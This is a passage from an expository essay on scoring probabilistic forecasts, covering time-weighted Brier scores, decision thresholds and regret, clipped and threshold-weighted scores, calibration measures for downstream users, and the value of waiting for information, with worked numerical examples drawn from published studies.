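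When a question could resolve at any time before its deadline, a firm can't use a table that shows accuracy by time before resolution, because it doesn't know when the question will resolve. If the firm is deciding on day 20 of a question with a 100-day deadline, it needs to know how accurate forecasts are 20 days after opening, or with 80 days left until the deadline. Questions with a fixed end, such as who will win an election, don't have this problem.

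### Forecasts for different deadlines

Researchers can also study distance by asking the same people, on the same day, about several deadlines. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

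Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons were less accurate the further ahead they were made. For each extra year, the Brier score worsened by about 0.005 on borders and 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average score than the other forecasters (0.034 against 0.057), but specialists in border disputes did not (0.097 against 0.092). The subject therefore affects both how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by having to act years ahead and how valuable it is to ask an expert.

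Error grows partly because more can happen in 25 years than in 5. Only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts for five years ahead concerned a country that declared itself within that period, compared with five of the 42 for 25 years. Someone who knew these frequencies and gave every country the same probability would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. This increase of 0.082 is about twice the 0.04 that the forecasters' trend implies. The forecasters' raw scores got worse over the longer period, but they kept an advantage over this simple method.

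Still, the evidence is thin. Those five cases involve only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the forecasters answered quickly on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. They rounded so many small risks down that 65% of all their answers were zero. A search published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving found only a few systematic studies of long-range forecasts, all with serious limitations. A new experiment would take at least ten years to produce results.

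### Skill and attention

Following the same questions doesn't guarantee following the same people. Those who update in the final week may be more capable or more interested than those who forecast once and left. Himmelstein and his co-authors deal with this in their 2021 paper by estimating the contributions separately:

accuracy = overall average + forecaster's skill + ease of the question + effect of the time left + error

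Some questions become much easier to forecast towards the end, while others hardly change. An alternative to late weighting is to judge each forecast against how well most people do on that question with the same time left. A late error still counts heavily against a forecaster, but an accurate early forecast also counts heavily in the forecaster's favour, because most people do badly at that stage.

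How much the adjustment helps in practice is less clear. The researchers split 188 questions into an earlier and a later half and estimated the skill of 326 forecasters on each. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 without an adjustment for timing and 0.40 with it. A more elaborate model that also allowed for timing gave 0.36. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. All three correlations show that skill carries over from one set of questions to another, though far from perfectly.

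The best way to combine forecasts may also depend on when they are made. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. In the IARPA tournament, markets beat the simple average of a poll. Polls did better than markets once researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for miscalibration. Their advantage was greatest at the start of long questions, when an early decision would be made. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) later found that who was forecasting mattered more than the system they used. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds, while markets and polls were statistically tied.

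Good forecasters also tend to update often and in small steps, according to earlier research that Schuler and colleagues review. In their own analysis of the IARPA data, people who made larger updates had worse scores under every method. Large updates are partly a sign of earlier mistakes, because someone whose first forecast was badly wrong has to make a large update to correct it. The result therefore doesn't mean that people would improve by making smaller updates.

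### Do scores that count timing find better forecasters?

Schuler and colleagues tested their late-weighted score in a simulation, where they could compare each score with the forecasters' true skill. Each run had 200 forecasters and 10 yes-or-no questions open for 90 days. They ran each of the 16 conditions 1,000 times. The conditions differed in how information arrived (four patterns) and in how often forecasters delayed their first forecast, either strategically or for other reasons such as lack of time.

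In the simulation, the average probability that a forecaster gives to the right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − δ + τ)))

where θ is the forecaster's skill, δ is the question's difficulty, λ is how much skill matters on that question, and τ rises from zero as information arrives. The actual forecasts vary randomly around this average.

In all 16 conditions, the scores that accounted for timing tracked true skill better than the plain Brier average, which ignores days without a forecast. The differences among the timing-aware scores were small on average, although late-weighted scores with linear or square-root weights gave more consistent results from run to run. Matching the weights to the way information arrived made little difference, so an organiser who can't predict when information will arrive would lose little by using a standard set of weights.

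The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about delay. Schuler and colleagues set the correlation between skill and each kind of delay to −0.5, so better forecasters tended to start earlier. When they set the correlations between forecasters' characteristics to zero, the late-weighted scores lost their advantage over the plain average. They suggest that their score works by treating a late start as evidence of low skill, which helps only if late starters do tend to be less skilled. In a real tournament, an excellent forecaster with a demanding job might start late on every question.

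The formula also shows why late accuracy on its own is weak evidence of skill. On a question with δ = 0 and λ = 1, an average forecaster (θ = 0) starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.50, and someone one standard deviation better (θ = 1) gives it 0.73. Once τ reaches 2, a little over halfway through if information arrives steadily, the average forecaster gives it 0.88 and the better one 0.95. The gap between the Brier scores of these typical forecasts shrinks from 0.178 to 0.012. Late in a question, forecasters who still haven't started stand out most, because they score 0.25 a day while nearly everyone else scores close to zero.

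Schuler and colleagues then applied the scores to real data from all four years of the Good Judgment Project, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. They measured agreement between scores with regression coefficients, where 1 would mean that two scores agreed fully on who was better. The plain average agreed only moderately with the timing-aware scores (0.63 to 0.69), while the timing-aware scores agreed almost completely with one another (0.94 to 1.00). The treatment of blank days therefore affected the results far more than the slope of the weights.

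The main evidence for preferring linear weights is that superforecasters had the largest advantage under them. Being in a team of superforecasters had a coefficient of −0.56 with the plain average and −0.85 with the linear late-weighted score, where more negative means better. But the coefficient was already −0.78 with the ignorance-prior score, which weights all days equally and counts a blank day as a 50% forecast. So 0.22 of the 0.29 difference between the plain average and the linear score came from changes other than late weighting, and only 0.07 came from the weights.

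The reasoning is also partly circular, since it assumes that a good score should favour superforecasters. The project had chosen them for their earlier plain Brier averages, so the fact that they stood out even more on a different score is of some interest. But they were also unusually committed and worked in teams with others like them. Any score that rewards constant attention would favour such a group, whether or not its members judged evidence better on a given day.

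Earlier research had found that an hour or less of training in probability, or working in a team, made ordinary forecasters more accurate. Schuler and colleagues found a benefit only on the plain average. They suggest that training and team discussions take time and so delay people's forecasts. However, Moore and colleagues looked at the forecasts people actually made and found that the benefits of training and teamwork did not vary with the date. If both findings are right, late weighting can't explain why the benefit disappeared, because a benefit that is equal on every date would appear under any set of weights. The blank days are again the more likely explanation, especially as the benefit also disappeared under the equal-weight scores that fill them in. Schuler and colleagues may also have missed a small benefit, since they used a very strict significance test to allow for the 29 characteristics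 they examined.

The forecasters had also been told how skipped questions would be scored. Moore and colleagues explain that people who skipped a question received the median score of others in their group, or of their teammates if they were in a team, so they had a reason to forecast only when they expected to beat that median. Scoring them years later as if they had said 50% on every blank day penalises them for following those incentives. A firm choosing whom to consult would learn more from the training result on the plain average, because it can ask for a forecast on the day it needs one.

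### Accuracy on the day of a decision

IARPA chose its questions for their relevance to US policy, but none of these studies ranks forecasters by their accuracy on the dates when officials or other users had to make a choice. Scores taken a month before resolution or halfway through a question are spot scores, but those dates have no particular connection to a decision. The near-perfect agreement among the timing-aware scores doesn't show how accurate forecasters were on decision dates either. Each score is an average over streams that lasted a mean of 112 days, and two such averages can agree closely without either one revealing a poor record in the third week.

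The Good Judgment Project's forecasts are public, so much of the data needed for a test already exists. A researcher could select questions linked to a scheduled decision, such as a vote on sanctions, and record the last day on which a forecast could have affected it. They could then score the forecasts in place on that day and see whether the ranking matched the one from whole-stream averages. It would be more useful to test which ranking better predicted accuracy at decision points on later questions.

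Using one day per question would reduce precision only a little, because all the daily scores on a question share one outcome and forecasters in Moore and colleagues' data answered 65 questions each on average. Finding the decision dates would be harder, because the researcher would have to set them without looking at how the questions resolved. Many of the forecasts would also be old ones carried forward, so the test would partly measure who had logged in recently.

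## How can a score reflect the cost of a wrong decision?

A score taken on the day of a decision can still penalise harmless errors as much as harmful ones. Suppose a firm will delay a launch if the chance of an attack is above 0.30. If the evidence justifies a forecast of 0.70, a forecast of 0.90 still leads the firm to delay, as it should. But if the evidence justifies 0.40, a forecast of 0.20 leads the firm to launch when it should delay. Both forecasts are off by 0.20, so each error adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score.

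### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and avoids a loss of L if the event happens. Someone who takes the precaution pays C either way. Someone who doesn't take it pays L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of p they expect to lose pL. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of costing errors to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

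In the library example, suppose a delay costs the firm $3 million and an attack after launch costs it $10 million. The threshold is then 3/10, or 0.30. If the firm uses A's forecast of 0.20, which is below the threshold, it launches, the attack comes, and its decision loss is $10 million. If it uses B's forecast of 0.60, which is above the threshold, it delays and loses $3 million. Without an attack, A's forecast would have led to no loss and B's to a loss of $3 million.

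L is the loss that the precaution avoids, which may be less than the whole damage. If a delay only reduced the damage from 10 to 4, L would be 6 and the threshold would rise to 3/6, or 0.50. The formula also assumes that the precaution doesn't affect whether the event happens. That is true of the attack on the library but not of many other risks. This matters for scoring because a precaution can prevent the outcome needed to score the forecast.

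The Brier score and the decision loss can rank A and B differently even in expectation. A has the better expected Brier score if the evidence on day 20 justified a chance below 0.40, but the firm does better with B's forecast if the evidence justified a chance above 0.30. If the justified chance was 0.35, A's expected Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.29. A's forecast is closer to 0.35, but it is below the 0.30 threshold, so the firm would launch, with an expected loss of 3.5. With B's forecast it would delay, with a loss of 3.

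### Scoring at one threshold

The simplest score based on costs is the decision-maker's regret, which is the difference between what the decision cost and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. A false alarm (taking the precaution when nothing happens) has a regret of C. A miss (skipping the precaution when the event happens) has a regret of L − C, since even the right choice would have cost C. Dividing both by L and writing c for the threshold C/L gives a standard set of charges:

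false alarm: c

miss: 1 − c

right choice: 0

With the firm's threshold of 0.30, the penalty is 0.70 for a miss and 0.30 for a false alarm. A's forecast on day 20 gets a penalty of 0.70, and B's gets 0.

This score is proper. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a charge of c(1 − q) if the firm takes the precaution and (1 − c)q if it doesn't. The first is smaller exactly when q is greater than c, so an honest report leads to the action with the lower expected charge. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove more generally that, with any number of actions, scoring a forecaster by a decision-maker's payoff is always proper if the decision-maker trusts the forecast and picks the best action for it.

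It isn't strictly proper, though, because every report on the same side of the threshold leads to the same action. A forecaster who believes 0.70 gets the same charge for reporting 0.31, 0.70 or 0.99. That is a problem if the costs change. If the firm learns on day 19 that a delay would cost 5 instead of 3, its threshold becomes 0.50, and it needs to know whether the forecaster believed 0.31 or 0.99.

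Single-threshold scores also use little of the available evidence. Two forecasters score differently on a question only when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If that happens on one question in ten, the other nine don't affect the comparison, even if one forecaster gives 0.35 and the other gives 0.95 on each.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

An evaluator who doesn't know the threshold can average the charges over all possible thresholds. Suppose the forecast is p and the event happens. Decision-makers with thresholds above p skip the precaution and miss the event. Adding up their charges gives

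∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

If the event doesn't happen, those with thresholds below p have taken the precaution for nothing, and their charges add up to

∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p² / 2

Doubling either result gives the Brier score, which is therefore twice the average regret of decision-makers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two, which doesn't affect any ranking. The whole difference between A's and B's Brier scores on day 20 comes from thresholds between 0.20 and 0.60, where their forecasts lead to different choices.

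*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example in which a better Brier score can look wrong to a human reader. A patient has a 10% risk. A model that forecasts 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100, and a model that forecasts 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. Many people would prefer the second model because it at least indicates some risk. Doctors with treatment thresholds below 10% should prefer it too, since a 0% forecast would lead them to withhold a treatment that is worth giving. But doctors with thresholds between 10% and 25% are better off with the 0% forecast, because the 25% forecast would lead them to treat the patient needlessly. If thresholds are evenly spread, the errors in this wider band outweigh those below 10%, so the 0% forecast gets the better score.

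Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). If the event happens, the weighted charges add up to the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −ln p. A threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.50, while the Brier score weights them equally. People have thresholds near zero when they would lose far less by taking the precaution than by suffering the disaster. The huge weights near zero make the penalty infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens.

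*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of single-threshold scores. It recommends plotting each forecaster's average score at every threshold, in a chart called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives each threshold.

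The earlier example of ten events that all happened shows how curves can cross. One forecaster gave nine events a probability of 1.00 and the tenth 0.001, while the other gave each 0.60. For thresholds between 0.001 and 0.60, only the first forecaster causes a miss. For thresholds above 0.60, the second causes ten misses and the first causes one. The second forecaster had the better logarithmic score because that score weights low thresholds so heavily.

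### Limiting the range of thresholds

For many decisions, most of the range from 0 to 1 is irrelevant. No doctor waits for a 90% chance of a dangerous infection before prescribing a harmless antibiotic. Flores and colleagues propose a clipped Brier score that averages regret only over thresholds from a to b. To clip a number is to raise it to a if it is below a and lower it to b if it is above b. The average regret is then

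[(y − clipped p)² − (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a))

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the firm isn't sure what a delay would cost and puts its threshold somewhere between a = 0.25 and b = 0.35. Clipping the forecasts to this range changes A's 0.20 to 0.25 and B's 0.60 to 0.35. If the attack comes, A's average regret is (0.75² − 0.65²)/0.2, or 0.70, and B's is zero. If it doesn't, A's is zero and B's is 0.30. Like a single-threshold score, the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below a get the same score, as do all forecasts above b. But when a forecaster believes the probability is between a and b, only reporting that exact probability gives the best expected score.

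Flores and colleagues tested the score on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, which is 1.66%, 2% or 3% depending on the guideline. Three ordinary models had the same Brier score, 0.0263. A fourth, trained to focus on a threshold of 2%, did much worse at 0.0415. On thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, however, the fourth model's score was 18% better than the others'. None of the models discriminated well (their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.61), so the result is better evidence that the choice of range can change which model scores best than that the best-scoring model would be useful to a clinic.

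Choosing the range of thresholds means judging how bad each kind of error is, and someone has to make that judgment before seeing which model it favours. Common measures have such a judgment built in. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that are right, counts a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.50. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three AI conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They also point out that, for a calibrated model, AUROC averages regret over thresholds set at the model's own forecasts. The relative weight of the two errors then depends on which probabilities the model produces, rather than on how the errors affect patients.

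### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use net benefit, which counts the people a test correctly leads a doctor to treat and subtracts a penalty for those treated needlessly. With a threshold of c and n patients,

net benefit = (correctly treated / n) − (needlessly treated / n) × c/(1 − c)

The factor c/(1 − c) comes from the threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 5% or more accepts up to 19 needless treatments for each necessary one, so each needless treatment counts 1/19 as much as a necessary one. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor can look up their own threshold and see whether the test improves on having no test.

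Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) use net benefit to criticise the Brier score in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a disease, such as an aggressive infection, that is fatal if missed but easy to cure if found, and assume that 20% of patients have it. One test detects half the cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Another detects 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients.

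| | Specific test | Sensitive test | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly treated | 100 | 190 | 200 | 0 |
| Needlessly treated | 40 | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.410 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

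At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test is clearly best and treating everyone comes second, but the Brier score ranks the specific test first and treating everyone last. These scores count a positive test as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%. Replacing those numbers with the actual disease rates after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better (0.117 to 0.139). The Brier score also favours a model that underestimates risk over one that overestimates it (0.154 to 0.171), although the overestimating model has the higher net benefit at all three thresholds in the table.

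Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, not the averaging itself. Net benefit at threshold c equals the share of patients with the disease minus the average charge divided by 1 − c, so at any one threshold it gives the same ranking as the charges that make up the Brier score. If the thresholds that matter run from 5% to 20%, the average regret is 0.093 for the specific test and 0.059 for the sensitive one, so a Brier score clipped to that range also ranks the sensitive test higher. When Flores and colleagues rescored the original scenarios with a clipped score, the rankings closely matched those from net benefit at 5%.

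The reply explains the problem but doesn't justify using the ordinary Brier score to choose a clinical test, the only use Assel and colleagues objected to. They say they have used the score in the early stages of building models and hadn't examined versions that account for costs. Both groups agree that someone has to say which thresholds are plausible. Net benefit is easier to explain to a doctor who knows their threshold, while the clipped score gives one number when the threshold is uncertain. Other popular measures share the Brier score's weakness. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found that the F score, which is common in machine learning, favoured the more specific test in a cancer example where missing a case could be fatal.

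### Scoring only the disasters

Judging forecasters only when a disaster has happened rewards them for exaggerating risks. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison in connection with the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to illustrate the problem with holding inquiries only after disasters.

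Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an organiser multiplies the squared error by w if the event happens and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected score by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If a score gives disasters 10 times the weight of other outcomes, someone who believes the chance of disaster is 5% should report 34% to get the best expected score. As the weight grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is also the best report when only disasters count.

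A single-threshold score with a low threshold also penalises a miss far more than a false alarm. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19 to 1, yet the score is still proper because that ratio determines the threshold. A forecaster who believes the risk is 6% can report 6% and trigger the precaution, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. An organiser who cares more about misses should therefore lower the threshold rather than change the squared error.

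Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to measure the effect of scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes. An ideal forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. An "extremist" added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12. This reversal happens when outcomes are hard to predict. If the ideal forecaster can predict most extremes, it still scores better on them.

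Threshold-weighted scores avoid the problem for quantities such as rainfall or financial losses. The threshold here is a level of severity, not a probability at which someone acts. The usual score for a quantity applies the Brier score to a separate question at every level ("Will losses be above $1 million?", "Will they be above $2 million?") and adds up the results. A threshold-weighted score counts only the questions above a chosen level, or gives them more weight, but it counts them on every occasion. A forecaster who predicts enormous losses on a quiet day therefore gets a worse score.

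In the simulation, a score of this type that kept only levels above the top 5% gave the ideal forecaster 0.018, the extremist 0.575, and a third forecaster, who gave the same long-run odds every time, 0.019. The score made exaggeration easy to detect but did little to separate real insight from a good knowledge of past frequencies. In several further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts, even when the extremes were what mattered.

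Some scores count only the occasions when an extreme event occurred, and judge only what the forecaster said would happen in that case. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, explains that such scores ignore how likely the forecaster thought the event was. They can show who best predicted how large a flood would be if one occurred, but not who warned that it was coming.

An evaluator can also check warnings without rewarding exaggeration by testing their calibration, which means grouping them by forecast instead of by outcome, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends. This would expose a forecaster who always says 90%, because disasters would follow far fewer than 90% of their warnings.

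### When the threshold is unknown

A public forecast may have thousands of users with different thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecast with a good Brier score can still serve some of them badly. In their example, half of all events happen, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from saying 0.50 every time. But over 100 events, a user with a threshold of 0.10 who follows the forecasts has 10 misses at 0.90 each and 10 false alarms at 0.10 each, for a total charge of 10. Taking the precaution every time would have led to 50 false alarms and a total charge of 5.

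The difference of 5 is the user's external regret, or how much better they could have done by sticking to one action. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with any bounded proper score, not just the Brier score. For each such score, some forecasts do as well as always stating the overall frequency of events, but leave some user with substantial external regret.

Calibration protects every user because no one can do better by reinterpreting calibrated forecasts. If events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, the best action for a 20% risk is also the best single action for that whole group of occasions, and the same is true of every other group. The forecaster in the example was badly miscalibrated, since 20% of the events given no chance happened. Correcting the two forecasts from 0 and 1 to 0.20 and 0.80 would lead the user with the 0.10 threshold to take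 the precaution every time, and the external regret would disappear.

U-calibration error measures how far a set of forecasts falls short of this protection. It is the largest external regret that any user whose payoffs lie within fixed limits could have. For yes-or-no events, an evaluator can estimate it by testing single thresholds one at a time, because the worst-off user's regret is at most twice the largest regret found this way.

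External regret is a lenient standard because it only compares a user's decisions with taking the same action every time. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, study a stricter standard called swap regret. Swap regret is how much better a user could have done by replacing every instance of one action with another, such as every launch with a delay, while leaving the other decisions unchanged.

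Suppose the firm has a third option, a limited release that costs 1 and reduces the damage from an attack to 4. The firm should then launch if the risk of an attack is below 17%, choose a limited release if it is between 17% and 50%, and delay if it is above 50%. The firm makes 100 of these decisions. The forecast is 10% for 50 of them, and 10 attacks follow. The forecast is 90% for the other 50, and 45 attacks follow.

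| What the firm does | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Follows the forecasts (launches on 0.10, delays on 0.90) | 250 |
| Always launches | 550 |
| Always chooses a limited release | 320 |
| Always delays | 300 |
| Follows the forecasts but replaces each launch with a limited release | 240 |

The firm has no external regret, since following the forecasts beat every fixed policy. But it has a swap regret of 10, because the forecasts of 0.10 should have been 0.20, and a limited release would have been better in those cases.

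Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this stricter standard into a measure of forecasts. They calculate how much better a user's decisions would have been if each forecast had been replaced with the frequency of the event on the occasions when that forecast was given. The calibration decision loss is the largest such improvement across all users whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

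The calibration decision loss differs from the usual measure, expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. In Hu and Wu's example, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.40 and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.60. The average gap is 0.20, but a person who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, since correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do. A firm with a threshold of 0.30 would lose if its forecasts of attacks had the same errors, because it would delay at 0.40, paying 3 to avoid an expected loss of only 2. Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is never more than twice the expected calibration error and never less than its square.

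Calibration decision loss can also find faults that U-calibration misses. Suppose half of the events happen, and a forecaster says 0.75 before each of those and 0.25 before each of the others. No user would have done better by using the overall frequency of 0.50 instead, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user who takes a precaution whenever the forecast is above 0.20 takes it every time, and could have skipped it half the time by learning that events forecast at 0.25 never happen. A low U-calibration error means that a user can do about as well with the forecasts as with the overall frequency, and a low calibration decision loss means that the user would also gain little by reinterpreting the forecasts.

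Neither measure shows that the forecasts are informative, since a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of attacks causes no regret of either kind. So the firm still has to compare forecasters by the losses their forecasts lead to.

### Measuring calibration from a limited record

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to fix a practical flaw in calibration decision loss. If a forecaster gives finely graded probabilities, each number may occur only once. The observed frequency after a forecast of 0.4137 is then either 0 or 1, and replacing the forecast with that frequency makes every decision perfect in hindsight. They describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities fall between 1/3 and 2/3. The measured loss is at least 1/9 in any sample, however large, although it should be zero.

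Bairaktari and colleagues change how the user reads the forecast. The user rounds each forecast to a point on a grid, randomly up or down so that the average stays the same, and then acts on the rounded number. Many forecasts then share the same value, so the evaluator has enough cases to compare that value with how often the event happened. A coarse grid loses detail and a fine one leaves too few cases at each point, so the method uses the spacing that balances the two errors. Users who round this way have a swap regret of at most four times the resulting measure, which is called soft-binned calibration decision loss.

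The new measure also needs less data than the best earlier one that gave users the same protection. Reducing its estimation error to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many forecasts, compared with 1,000 times as many for the earlier measure. But it still needs a lot of data for rare disasters. The number of grid points a record can support grows roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts, so 100 past forecasts support a spacing of about 0.10. On that grid, a forecast of 0.02 is rounded to zero four times in five, so a decision-maker who would act on a 1% risk would usually do nothing. They would need something like 10,000 past forecasts to use a spacing as fine as their own threshold.

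## How much should each date count?

A forecast is useful for a decision only if it could still change that decision. In the 1960s, decision theorists measured this usefulness as the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* uses the example of a company bidding for a construction contract that will go to the lowest bidder. Suppose the company expects the job to cost 480 and thinks the lowest rival bid will be around 1,100, with a standard deviation of 120. Its best bid is 966, which wins 87% of the time and brings an expected profit of 422. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it and make 620 on average, so it should pay up to 198 to find out.

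Raiffa and Schlaifer's textbook from the same decade, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treats the value of information together with opportunity loss, another name for regret. A perfect forecast would remove all of a decision-maker's regret, so the expected regret from acting on present evidence is the most that any forecast could be worth.

### What a forecast is worth before the launch

In the library example, a delay costs the firm $3 million and an attack after launch costs it $10 million. Suppose the firm has no forecasters yet and its own estimate of the risk is 0.25, which is below its action threshold of 0.30. It therefore launches, with an expected loss of $2.5 million. The table shows how much the firm would gain from different forecasts before day 20.

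| What the firm learns before choosing | Expected loss | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | – |
| Whether the attack will happen | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| A forecast of 0.60 (30% chance) or 0.10 (70% chance) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| A forecast of 0.28 or 0.22 (equal chances) | 2.5 | 0 |

With perfect information, the firm would delay only when an attack is coming, so its expected cost would be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The saving of 1.75 over launching on its own estimate equals its expected regret from that launch, since there is a 25% chance that delaying would have saved it 7.

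The second forecast is worth 0.9 because it is sometimes high enough to stop the launch. The forecast is 0.60 in 30% of cases, and launching then has an expected loss of 6, so the firm saves 3 by delaying. When the forecast is 0.10, the firm launches, as it would have done anyway. The last forecast is worth nothing because the firm launches whichever number it gets.

One forecaster can even improve accuracy more than another and be worth less. Suppose one gives a probability of 0.29 six times in seven and 0.01 otherwise, while another gives 0.32 three times in ten and 0.22 otherwise. Both are calibrated. Compared with the firm's own forecast of 0.25, the first improves the expected Brier score by 0.0096 and the second by only 0.0021. But the first is worth nothing to the firm because it never changes the firm's decision, while the second is worth 0.06 because it sometimes leads the firm to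 delay.

Free information can't make a well-reasoned decision worse on average, as Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931 and I. J. Good proved again in a better-known 1967 paper. An exception is when other people react to what the decision-maker knows, as attackers might if they could read the firm's forecasts.

Once the firm has launched and can't undo it, every forecast in the table is worth nothing for that choice.

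### Waiting for the next forecast

A firm that can postpone its choice may do better to wait for a forecast than to act now. Suppose the forecast of 0.60 or 0.10 will arrive next week, and delaying the launch until then adds 0.5 to the firm's loss. Waiting gives an expected loss of 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, compared with 2.5 from launching now, so the forecast is still worth 0.4 after subtracting the loss from waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

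Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, work out when waiting pays. They imagine the organiser of a Saturday event who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or at a higher cost on Friday, and who suffers a larger loss if the event goes ahead in bad weather. On Friday the organiser faces the ordinary choice and cancels if the forecast is above the threshold. On Thursday, the expected cost of waiting is

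p′C + (1 − p′)rL

where C is the cost of cancelling on Friday, L is the loss from bad weather, p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will be above the threshold, and r is the chance of bad weather if it isn't. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if that costs less than waiting.

The same reasoning applies to the firm. Suppose a delay would cost 2 if the firm announced it today, but 3 if it waited for next week's forecast. Under the ordinary rule, the firm would delay today because its estimate of 0.25 is above 2/10. But if holding the launch for a week costs nothing extra, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the firm should wait.

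Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on 2,760 summer days in Stockholm, using temperature forecasts made 108 and 36 hours ahead. They compared it with three simpler strategies: always deciding on the early forecast, always waiting for the later one, and applying the ordinary threshold on both dates. Their rule did best overall, though applying the ordinary threshold on both dates sometimes did slightly better when late cancellation was expensive. They attribute this mostly to chance. In 10,000 simulated cases that fitted the rule's assumptions exactly, no simpler strategy ever beat it.

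To use the rule, the organiser needs to know the current chance of bad weather and how much the forecast is likely to change by Friday. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) argues that forecast providers should consider publishing information about likely changes. A tournament could score predictions of these changes quickly, since it is clear by Friday whether the forecast went above the threshold. It would have to use someone else's Friday forecast, because forecasters could otherwise adjust their own to make their predictions come true.

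Later information can also make an earlier forecast worthless. Suppose the firm can wait a second week, at a further loss of 0.5, for an audit that will settle whether the attack is coming. If the first week's forecast is 0.10, launching has an expected loss of 1, while waiting for the audit has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. If the forecast is 0.60, delaying has a loss of 3, while waiting for the audit has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3. The firm waits for the audit in both cases, so the forecast, which was worth 0.9 without the audit, is now worth nothing.

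### A weight for every date

An evaluator often doesn't know exactly when people will use a forecast. A reasonable rule is to weight each date by the probability that someone will make a decision that day and by the stakes of that decision.

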